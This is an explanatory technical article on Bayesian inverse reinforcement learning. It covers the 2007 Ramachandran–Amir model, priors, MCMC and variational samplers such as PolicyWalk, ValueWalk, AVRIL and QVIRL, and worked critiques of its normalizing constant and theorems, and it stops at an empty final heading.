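# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a distribution over reward functions from behaviour

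## How demonstrations become a distribution over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer a probability distribution over reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Earlier methods returned a single reward function. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that most large applications still do, including route-finding in Google Maps.

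### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

The demonstrator's task is modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choice over time. An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities T(s,a,s′) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend on the state alone, because demonstrations usually give little information about the worth of individual actions.

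A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To compare actions one needs the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), which is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V*(s′)

Here V*(s′) is the highest Q-value of any action in s′. A policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q-value.

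Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward function to find a good policy. Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning: given measurements of an agent's behaviour, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, determine the reward function it is optimising. Control theorists had asked a version of the question in the 1960s, and economists in the 1970s. Sometimes the aim is to learn the reward function itself, as when a biologist models an animal. In apprenticeship learning, the aim is for the learner to do the expert's job. The learner could copy the expert's actions directly, but with a reward function it can compute a new policy if the environment changes.

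### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. In each state, the expert's action must have a Q-value at least as high as every other action's. For a known policy, these conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards. Any reward that is the same in every state, such as zero, satisfies them because it makes every policy optimal.

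To choose a single reward function, Ng and Russell used a linear program to find the one that best separates the expert's actions from the alternatives. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list two additions. The first is a cap, Rmax, on the size of rewards, because otherwise scaling them up would improve the program's score without limit. The second is a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, for users who want most states to have zero reward. These preferences are sensible, but the demonstrations don't justify them.

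Ramachandran and Amir use an MDP with four states, s0 to s3, to show that different rewards can explain the same policy. The expert's action in s1 leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. All other actions are deterministic, and the expert's policy keeps bringing it back to s1. A high reward at s1 would explain this policy, but so would a high reward at s2 or s3, because s1 leads to both. A method that returns only one of these three explanations discards the other two without any evidence against them.

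Longer observation does not cure this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, supposed that the observer knows a noisy agent's policy π perfectly, down to the probability of each action in each state. Their agent values randomness in its own choices, with weight λ, as well as reward. Take any function v on the states whatever. The reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

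then produces exactly the policy π. A count of unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions, a reward that may depend on the action has nk numbers in it. The policy supplies only n(k−1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n numbers remain free. What the policy cannot separate is the reward an action brings at once from the value of the state it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to an added constant, after seeing agents pursue it under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Rewards that depend only on the state leave less freedom, and the same paper gives conditions for identifying those. A learner with a few dozen demonstrations from one environment has nothing like this, and must also cope with not knowing the policy exactly.

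### The model of the expert

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, so it is not, for example, taking random actions to explore. They also assume that its policy is stationary, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state, not on the time or earlier events. Stationarity lets them treat the state-action pairs in the demonstrations O = {(s1,a1), …, (sk,ak)} as independent given the reward, and multiply their probabilities.

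For a single pair they use an exponential form:

P((s_i,a_i) | R) = (1/Z_i) exp(α Q*(s_i,a_i,R))

The rationality coefficient α represents the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to pick good actions. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. In between, it makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose little reward are more common than those that lose a lot. Such an expert is usually called Boltzmann-rational, after the physics formula of the same form. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the observed state-action pairs gives the likelihood of the demonstrations, (1/Z) exp(α E(O,R)), where E(O,R) is the sum of the Q-values of the observed actions.

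Bayes' rule then turns the prior P(R), the learner's distribution over rewards before seeing anything, into the posterior, the distribution afterwards:

P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O) = (1/Z′) exp(α E(O,R)) P(R)

This is equation 3 in their paper. Ramachandran's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), describes the procedure as building a generative model of decisions and inverting it. The learner does not need a complete policy or an infallible expert, and conflicting evidence leaves a wider posterior. The approach also does not depend on the exponential form of the likelihood. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that using a different model of the expert, including a systematically irrational one, changes only the likelihood.

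### Choosing a prior

Most of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir consider treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. If the learner knows nothing about the rewards in advance, they suggest a uniform distribution between −Rmax and Rmax, or a flat prior over all real numbers if Rmax is also unknown. The flat prior is risky because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how the expert behaves, so the posterior remains spread out to infinity however much data there is.

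In many real problems, most states have negligible rewards, so a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero is suitable. The Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), has a sharper peak at zero and fatter tails, which makes it better suited to problems with an occasional large reward. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. However, the version in the paper is symmetric, so it makes high and low rewards equally likely. An asymmetric Beta would be needed to represent a belief that goals are rare.

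The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, drops the independence assumption:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. The parameter J controls how strongly neighbours' rewards are tied together (a negative J pulls them towards the same sign), and H shifts the rewards up or down overall. Ramachandran and Amir built this Ising prior for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards. A state is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked, and states with similar lists tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. On generated games, the Ising prior recovered the rewards with clearly less error than the uniform and Gaussian priors. This is a modest test,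 since the prior was chosen to fit the domain, but it shows that including structural knowledge about a problem in the prior can improve the inferred rewards.

### The most probable reward or the mean

Users often want a single reward function rather than a full posterior, and there are several ways to get one. One is to take the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Theorem 2 of Ramachandran and Amir states that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior. The paper gives no proof, but the logarithm of the Laplace density is a penalty on absolute rewards, like the one in Ng and Russell's linear program, so that penalty can be read as an implicit prior.

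Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, as the four-state example suggests, and the highest peak may represent the distribution poorly. The mean also minimises the expected squared error of the estimated reward.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), argue for using the reward at the posterior's peak (the MAP reward) rather than the posterior mean. The mean averages over infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the observed behaviour, and it can be inconsistent with that behaviour too. Their example is a chain of five states with γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4; the other returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between, so the expert always tries to go right. The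 learner sees the optimal action in every state and has to estimate only the two end rewards, with priors centred on the true values, but the posterior mean still makes the returning action optimal in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, the mean gives the wrong action in two states. The MAP reward gives the right policy in both cases.

Their larger experiments gave more mixed results than the example. In 24 by 24 gridworlds with 36 unknown reward weights, and with the same Gaussian prior and likelihood for both estimates, the policy from the MAP reward lost 0.16 in value against the expert's, while the policy from the mean lost 2.21. In 32 by 32 gridworlds with 256 weights, the losses were 0.77 and 0.90. Under a uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights at all four problem sizes where both methods ran. The mean therefore does well as an estimate of the reward itself, as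 measured by squared error, while the MAP reward is more likely to reproduce the expert's behaviour. Reproducing that behaviour is not obviously the right goal for a learner who has to act, since Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises expected loss over the posterior.

### A worked example

Suppose the expert starts in a state with reward 0 and can move to A or B, where it then stays forever. Let γ = 0.5 and α = 2. Staying in A is worth R(A) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2R(A). Moving there takes one step, which halves this value, so the Q-value of moving to A is R(A). Likewise, the Q-value of moving to B is R(B). The learner considers three candidates for (R(A), R(B)): (1,0), which favours A; (0,1), which favours B; and (1,1), which leaves the expert indifferent. Each has prior probability 1/3.

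Under a candidate reward R, a Boltzmann-rational expert moves to A with probability exp(2R(A)) / [exp(2R(A)) + exp(2R(B))], which is 0.881 for (1,0), 0.119 for (0,1) and 0.5 for (1,1). After the expert moves to A, multiplying each probability by its prior of 1/3 and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives posteriors of 0.587, 0.080 and 0.333. After a second move to A, they are 0.746, 0.014 and 0.240.

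The first move leaves the probability of the indifferent reward, (1,1), unchanged because its likelihood of 0.5 equals the average of the three likelihoods. Its probability falls from the second move on, because an indifferent expert would sometimes go to B and this one has not. If the second move had gone to B instead, the probability of (1,1) would have risen to 0.543.

Some rewards can't be distinguished by observing more of the expert's behaviour, because the likelihood depends only on α times the difference between R(A) and R(B). For example, (2,1) predicts the same behaviour as (1,0) when α is the same, and (2,0) with α = 1 predicts the same behaviour as (1,0) with α = 2. Any preference among these rewards has to come from the prior.

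### The missing denominator

The example divides by a sum over both actions, and that sum differs from one candidate to the next. It is exp(2) + 1, about 8.39, for (1,0) and (0,1), but 2 exp(2), about 14.78, for (1,1). Ramachandran and Amir call this sum Z_i. For their exponential form to be a probability distribution over actions, Z_i has to equal Σ_b exp(α Q*(s_i,b,R)), which depends on the reward R. Equation 3 nevertheless folds the Z_i and P(O) into a single "normalizing constant" Z′. Ramachandran and Amir write that Z′ is hard to compute but cancels, because their sampling algorithm, PolicyWalk, needs only the ratio of the posterior at two rewards. P(O) does cancel, since it is the same for every reward, but the product of the Z_i generally does not. The same error affects the proof of their theorem on the sampler's speed, which discards the constant and works with α E(O,R) alone.

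The omission changes the answer in the example:

| Evidence | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move to A, with the denominator | 0.587 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Two moves to A, with the denominator | 0.746 | 0.014 | 0.240 |
| One move to A, without it | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| Two moves to A, without it | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.495 |

Without the denominator, (1,0) and (1,1) both score exp(2) for every move to A, so they stay tied even after a thousand moves. Including the denominator multiplies the odds of (1,1) against (1,0) by 8.39/14.78, or about 0.57, for each move to A. Ten moves reduce even odds to about 0.0035.

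The general case is worse than a tie because Q-values never fall when a reward rises, so the numerator alone favours high rewards everywhere. Under a uniform prior, equation 3 with a constant Z′ is highest when R(s) = Rmax in every state, whatever the expert did. This constant reward is the degenerate solution that Ng and Russell set out to exclude. A Laplace prior does not help if α exceeds 1/(2σ), because an extra unit of reward then always adds more to the score than the penalty removes. Theorem 2 therefore cannot hold for equation 3 with a constant Z′. The linear program compares the expert's action with the alternatives, but the Bayesian model makes that comparison only in the denominator.

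Omitting the denominator may have little effect on the learned policy. In the example, the mean reward after one move is still higher for A than for B (0.94 against 0.53; the correct figures are 0.92 and 0.41), so a learner acting on the mean would go to A either way. But the omission distorts the distribution over rewards, which is what Bayesian IRL adds. Ramachandran and Amir report that their experiments sampled equation 3, but they don't state whether the code included the sum.

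Most later authors include the sum and credit the result to the 2007 model, as Choi and Kim did in 2011 and Bajgar and colleagues did in 2026. Bajgar and colleagues stated in 2024 that the terms that cancel are the environment's transition probabilities and P(O), which don't vary with the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis came closest to objecting in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). They restated the original posterior without the sum, called the exponential term an "ad hoc choice" and probably the approach's weakest point, and used the full formula in their own model.

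In robotics, Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, studied learners that score whole trajectories instead of single actions. They proved that ignoring the denominator is harmless when it is the same for every reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this requires the features of all possible trajectories to form a sphere around zero, which is a very special case. In one of their examples, a robot learns whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. Holding it horizontally scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward, the best score that reward allows, and about −1.6 under the "vertical" reward, the worst score that reward allows. If the person holds the cup horizontally, a learner that uses only the numerator concludes that they want it vertical, because −1.6 is higher than −5, and it becomes more confident in this mistake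 as it trusts the person more.

They then simulated 100 people in each of three tasks, pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee, with three demonstrations per person and rationality coefficients of 5 and 25. Learners that ignored the denominator had the largest errors throughout. Those tasks have a continuum of possible trajectories, so the denominator is an integral that nobody can compute exactly. When the expert chooses from a short list of actions, as in the original model, the denominator is a sum that takes almost no computation once the Q-values are available. Most of the computation goes into getting the Q-values for each candidate reward.

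## Computing the posterior

In an environment with 100 states, the posterior is a distribution over 100 unknown rewards, and no formula gives its mean or spread. Ramachandran and Amir estimate them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The average of the visited reward functions approximates the posterior mean, and their spread shows how uncertain the learner should be. Each step compares the probabilities of two reward functions, which requires the optimal Q-values under both. Finding the Q-values for a reward function means solving a planning problem, and the walk may need thousands of steps. A learner can use human comparisons between trajectories as evidence without any planning, but a learner that has only demonstrations needs the Q-values.

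### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward vectors. Each vector contains one reward per state, and neighbouring vectors differ by a step size δ in a single state. The walk starts at a random vector and finds the optimal policy π for it by policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to any actions that do better. PolicyWalk then repeats these steps:

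1. Pick a neighbour R̃ of the current reward R uniformly at random.
2. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R̃.
3. Check whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses. If so, repair the policy by policy iteration, starting from π. If not, keep π.
4. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃ | O)/P(R | O)}. Otherwise stay at R with the old policy.

The saving in computation comes from steps 2 and 3. For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R, where T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. Changing one state's reward by δ therefore adds δ times one column of the inverse matrix to V^π. A small change often leaves the policy optimal. When it doesn't, the new optimal policy is usually similar enough to the old one that policy iteration finds it in a few rounds.

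In the earlier example, an expert can move to A or B, with γ = 0.5 and α = 2. Suppose it has moved to A twice, the prior is uniform, δ = 0.5, and the walk is at R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 0.5. If the walk proposes raising R(B) to 1, A ties with B but is still optimal, so the policy stays the same. The probability of two moves to A falls from 0.534 to 0.25, so the walk accepts with probability 0.25/0.534, or 0.47. Suppose it accepts and then proposes R(B) = 1.5. The check fails because B is now better, so policy iteration switches the action to B. The probability of two moves to A falls to 0.072, so the walk accepts with probability 0.29. These figures include the likelihood's denominator, which is needed for the acceptance ratio at every step.

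### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. They simulated two imperfect experts. One used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, with a learning rate that kept it close to the optimal policy but prevented it from reaching it. The other maximised its reward over a fixed number of future steps, slightly fewer than the task's horizon. The baseline was Ng and Russell's algorithm, which is at a disadvantage here because it assumes an optimal expert.

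With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards, and the resulting policies lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir call the improvement substantial, but they give the results only as graphs and don't report running times or the value of α.

Ramachandran and Amir examined the posterior in an MDP with 16 states. They generated rewards, kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them next to PolicyWalk's samples for two of the states. The two sets of points look alike. Comparing distributions is a more relevant test of a Bayesian method than measuring the error of a single estimate, but this comparison covers two states in one small problem and was judged by eye.

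### What Theorem 4 proves

An MCMC walk gives the right averages if it runs for long enough, but that can take an impractical number of steps. Ramachandran and Amir state in their Theorem 4 that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within error ε of the posterior in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, where N is the number of states. The theorem requires Rmax, the cap on the size of rewards, to be O(1/N), so the cap must shrink as the number of states grows.

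The proof uses a 1991 result by Applegate and Kannan about random walks on an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 2d. Suppose the logarithm of the density changes by at most L per unit of distance and never dips more than β below the straight line between two points on its graph. The walk then needs O(n²d²L²e^(2β) log(1/ε)) steps to get within ε of the target distribution. A small β rules out deep valleys between peaks, which could trap the walk on one side.

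Ramachandran and Amir take f to be α times the sum of the Q-values of the N observed actions. Every Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ), so β = 2αN·Rmax/(1−γ). If Rmax = c/N for some constant c, the N cancels and the bound is polynomial. If Rmax is fixed, the factor e^(2β) grows exponentially with the number of states.

The theorem avoids deep valleys by severely limiting how much the data can affect the posterior. Because of the cancellation, f varies by at most 2αc/(1−γ) over the whole cube, so all the demonstrations together can change the relative probability of two rewards by at most a constant factor, however large N is. Including the likelihood's denominator at most doubles the exponent of that factor.

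For example, let c = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 2, with two actions in each state. With 100 states, the actions' Q-values differ by at most 0.18, and the expert picks the better action with probability at most 0.59. With 1,000 states, that probability is at most 0.51, so the expert chooses almost at random. The expected evidence from each action shrinks roughly as 1/N², so N actions provide less evidence in total as the environment grows. The bound is also too loose to be useful here, because the factor e^(2β), which it treats as a constant, is e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34.

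Ramachandran and Amir write that the cap is "not really a restriction", because the learner can scale up the mean reward afterwards without changing the optimal policy. Rescaling does preserve the optimal policy for a given reward, but it doesn't recover the original posterior. Rewards affect the likelihood only through their product with α, so making them N times smaller at fixed α has the same effect as dividing α by N. The walk therefore samples the posterior for a nearly random expert instead of a reliable one. Multiplying α by N would preserve the original model, but it would also put N back into β and make the bound exponential.

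Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the bound grows with the square of the number of states and doesn't apply to infinite state spaces. Quadratic growth would be tolerable, and the cap on rewards is the more serious problem. PolicyWalk may still converge quickly in practice, but Theorem 4 doesn't guarantee that it will when the demonstrations are informative.

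### Concentrating on relevant states

In a large environment, most states may be far from anything the expert did. Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, propose focusing the inference on states similar to those the expert visited. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, explains why PolicyWalk wastes steps on remote states. Changing the reward of such a state barely affects the posterior probability, so PolicyWalk nearly always accepts the change and its estimate of that reward wanders.

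The modified algorithm gives each state a relevance score between 0 and 1, based on its similarity to the demonstrated states. It draws a state at random and uses the score as the probability of proposing a change there. It also has a cooling schedule that raises the acceptance ratio to an increasing power, which pushes the walk towards the posterior's peaks.

Michini tested these changes in a 15 by 15 grid divided into five rooms. The learner saw 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, from an expert who took a random action 5% of the time. Error was the number of demonstrated actions that differed from the optimal policy for the current reward. PolicyWalk levelled off at about 500 such actions after roughly 600 sampling steps. Cooling alone reached the same level about three times faster. Adding the relevance scores made convergence about ten times faster than PolicyWalk's and cut the final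 error by about half. Narrowing the definition of similarity sped up convergence but raised the final error.

Part of this gain comes from turning the walk into a search for the most probable reward, so it no longer samples the posterior. The cooling power in the test started at 25 and rose by 1 every 50 steps. At a power of 25, a reward that is twice as probable as another is treated as 2^25, or about 34 million, times as probable.

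The relevance scores also obscure uncertainty about the rewards of remote states. If the demonstrations carry no information about a remote state's reward, the posterior there should be as wide as the prior, and the sampled rewards should vary accordingly. The modified algorithm starts every reward at the prior's peak and rarely changes those of remote states, so its samples make the learner look certain about the states for which it has the least information. This does little harm if the learner only needs to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, but it matters if the learner has to act more carefully where rewards are uncertain.

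### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues removed the planning problem by reversing the direction of the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and then uses the Bellman equation to read off the rewards:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

Converting the Q-values to rewards takes one pass through the state-action pairs. The Q-values give the likelihood, and the rewards give the prior. Since the conversion stretches some regions of the space more than others, the prior needs a correction factor, the determinant of a matrix that depends on the transitions and the best actions. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting this factor made no significant difference in practice. If rewards depend only on the state, ValueWalk samples the state values V* instead, so that there are as many values as rewards.

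The reversed calculation also makes it easy to compute the gradient of the posterior. ValueWalk uses the gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes distant points that are still probable. PolicyWalk's small random steps, by contrast, produce long runs of very similar samples. To compare the methods fairly, Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample, meaning the time needed to obtain as much information as one independent draw would give. They also built a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives the seconds per effective sample on three gridworlds:

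| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

With 144 states, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values makes it another 24 times faster. At these rates, the original PolicyWalk would need almost three days to draw a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk, which uses both changes, would need 13 minutes. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors in any of the nine states, so the speedup did not reduce accuracy there.

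The samples from that grid also show why the full distribution is useful. The expert walks to a corner that ends the episode and has a true reward of 10, but the posterior for this corner includes mildly negative rewards, because an expert might head for an exit if staying elsewhere is worse. In the samples, the corner's reward is negative only when other states' rewards are negative too, and an approximation that treats each state separately would miss this dependence.

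ValueWalk can also handle continuous states by sampling the parameters of a neural network that computes the Q-values. On three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft), ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, even though the networks had at most two layers of 24 units. Chan and van der Schaar's approximate method, AVRIL, took one to five minutes on the same tasks. ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations, but its running time is a strong reason to accept an approximation when using larger networks.

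### AVRIL: one Q-function for every reward

Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation problem. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied this idea in AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning). One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward. Strictly, every reward drawn from this distribution has its own Q-values, and finding them would bring back the planning problem. AVRIL instead trains a single Q-function alongside the reward distribution, a step that Chan and van der Schaar themselves call "theoretically suspect". For each demonstrated transition from (s,a) to (s′,a′), training maximises

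log [exp(αQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ(s,b))] − KL(q‖p) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

The first term favours Q-values that predict the expert's actions. The second penalises the difference between the reward distribution q and the prior p. The third, weighted by the coefficient λ, links the two networks by favouring reward distributions under which the reward implied by the Q-function is probable.

AVRIL needs only recorded trajectories, not a model of the environment. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records of decisions about ventilators and antibiotics, and it predicted held-out decisions more accurately than the other methods they tested. However, this accuracy doesn't show whether the reward distribution is right, because nobody knows the clinicians' true reward function.

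The objective itself is a reason for doubt, because λ can determine the width of the distribution regardless of the amount of evidence. Suppose the prior is a standard normal and the Q-function implies a reward of exactly 0 for some demonstrated state-action pair. The sum of the last two terms is then largest when q has variance 1 − λ, and if λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. Seeing the same transition a hundred times doesn't change this variance, because it multiplies both terms by a hundred.

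Experiments show the same sensitivity. On a nine-state gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AVRIL that knew the environment's dynamics. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 removed nearly all the uncertainty, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

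Bajgar and colleagues' own method, QVIRL (Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning), appeared in August 2026. It also uses variational inference, but puts a Gaussian distribution on the Q-values themselves. The learner can then measure how uncertain it is about which actions are best, and use this to act cautiously or request informative demonstrations.

For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs an embedding vector and the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value. Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. These correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action's Q-value in a state leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. The posterior can therefore be narrow for the differences between Q-values while remaining wide for their overall level.

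QVIRL obtains the reward distribution from the same Bellman equation as ValueWalk, but the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. It therefore uses a method published by Charles Clark in 1961, which takes the actions one at a time and replaces each successive maximum with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance. Averaging the expert's action probabilities over uncertain Q-values has no exact formula either, so QVIRL uses the approximation

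P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp(−α(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3α²v_ab/π²))

where μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and v_ab is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. The more uncertain this difference is, the closer the prediction comes to even odds. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior. The fit term averages each action's probability before taking the logarithm, whereas the standard variational objective averages the logarithms. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore not find exactly the Gaussian that the standard objective selects, so the method has to prove itself in tests.

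The main test used 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds with five demonstrations of five steps each. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples per gridworld as a reference. A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time:

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of true rewards inside the 90% interval | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Share of expert action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
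| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

AVRIL did badly even though Bajgar and colleagues chose its λ to match ValueWalk as closely as possible on separate gridworlds. QVIRL's intervals were about as reliable as ValueWalk's, but the test was easy because the true rewards came from the same Gaussian that the learners used as their prior. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have achieved 90% coverage. If the Gaussian's standard deviation was 3, that learner's log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, so they could not add much to the prior. QVIRL's predicted policy was almost as far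 from ValueWalk's as AVRIL's was, so good intervals for individual rewards don't guarantee accurate predictions of behaviour.

QVIRL is fast enough for problems far beyond the reach of earlier Bayesian methods. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core for every task except two Atari games, which QVIRL learned from raw pixels. Pong took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor, and Space Invaders took about 7 hours. With 20 expert trajectories per game, QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function, scored 20.0 and 740. Given the standard errors, the two methods performed about equally well, but QVIRL also provides a distribution over rewards.

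There is less evidence that this distribution is accurate. The log-likelihood of held-out expert actions in Pong was −2.09 for QVIRL and −12.43 for IQ-Learn. If these are averages per action, both are worse than the −1.79 that guessing uniformly among the game's six standard actions would give. Outside small, finite environments, QVIRL needs a coefficient that sets the weight of the prior against the demonstrations, and the gridworld test did not require choosing one. Bajgar and colleagues had no MCMC posterior for either game, so they could not check whether the reward intervals in those games were the right width.

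## Choosing a policy and asking for more evidence

A learner with thousands of sampled rewards still has to settle on one policy. Ramachandran and Amir score a policy π under a reward R by its shortfall in each state, V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R), which is the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's own. They combine the shortfalls with a p-norm:

L_p(R,π) = (Σ_s |V*(s,R) − V^π(s,R)|^p)^(1/p)

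At p = 1 the loss is the sum of the shortfalls, and higher values of p give more weight to the largest ones. According to Theorem 3 of their paper, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward minimises the expected loss for every p. If so, the learner can average its samples, solve one planning problem and discard the rest of the distribution.

### When the mean is enough

The proof uses the same linearity as PolicyWalk. For a fixed policy π, V^π(s,R) = w(s,π)·R, where w(s,π) lists the expected discounted visits to each state when the policy starts from s. Averaging over the posterior gives E[V^π(s,R)] = w(s,π)·E[R], which is the policy's value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward maximises this value in every state. The expected shortfall in a state is E[V*(s,R)] − E[V^π(s,R)], and π affects only the second term, so this policy also minimises the expected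 shortfall in every state. The theorem therefore holds for a single starting state and for any sum of shortfalls over states, including p = 1.

Ramachandran and Amir then conclude that the policy minimises the expected norm for all p, but this doesn't follow. When p is above 1, the norm depends on whether several shortfalls occur under the same reward, and that can't be determined from the expected shortfalls.

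A small counterexample has γ = 0.5 and two starting states. Each action leads to an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever, so (as in the earlier example) moving there is worth that state's reward. In state 1, option A is worth r_A + 0.1 and option B is worth r_B. In state 2, A is worth r_A and B is worth r_B + 0.1. The posterior gives equal probability to (r_A, r_B) = (1,0) and (0,1). Since r_A and r_B both have mean 0.5, the 0.1 bonus determines which option has the higher expected value, and the mean-optimal policy takes A in state 1 and B in state 2.

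| Policy | Shortfalls under (1,0) | Shortfalls under (0,1) | Expected loss, p = 1 | Expected loss, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 1, B in state 2 | 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A in both states | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The mean-optimal policy always loses 0.9 in one of the states. Taking A in both states loses nothing half the time. The other half, it loses 0.9 in one state and 1.1 in the other, but at p = 2 these losses combine to only 1.42.

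The error does little practical harm because the 2007 experiments measured policy loss at p = 1, and later work mostly averages over starting states. The part of the theorem that survives is a strong result, but it is awkward for Bayesian IRL because a learner that must commit to a fixed policy and cares only about expected value needs only the posterior mean. The spread of the posterior matters only if the learner wants to avoid bad outcomes or can ask for more evidence.

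### Bounding the worst cases

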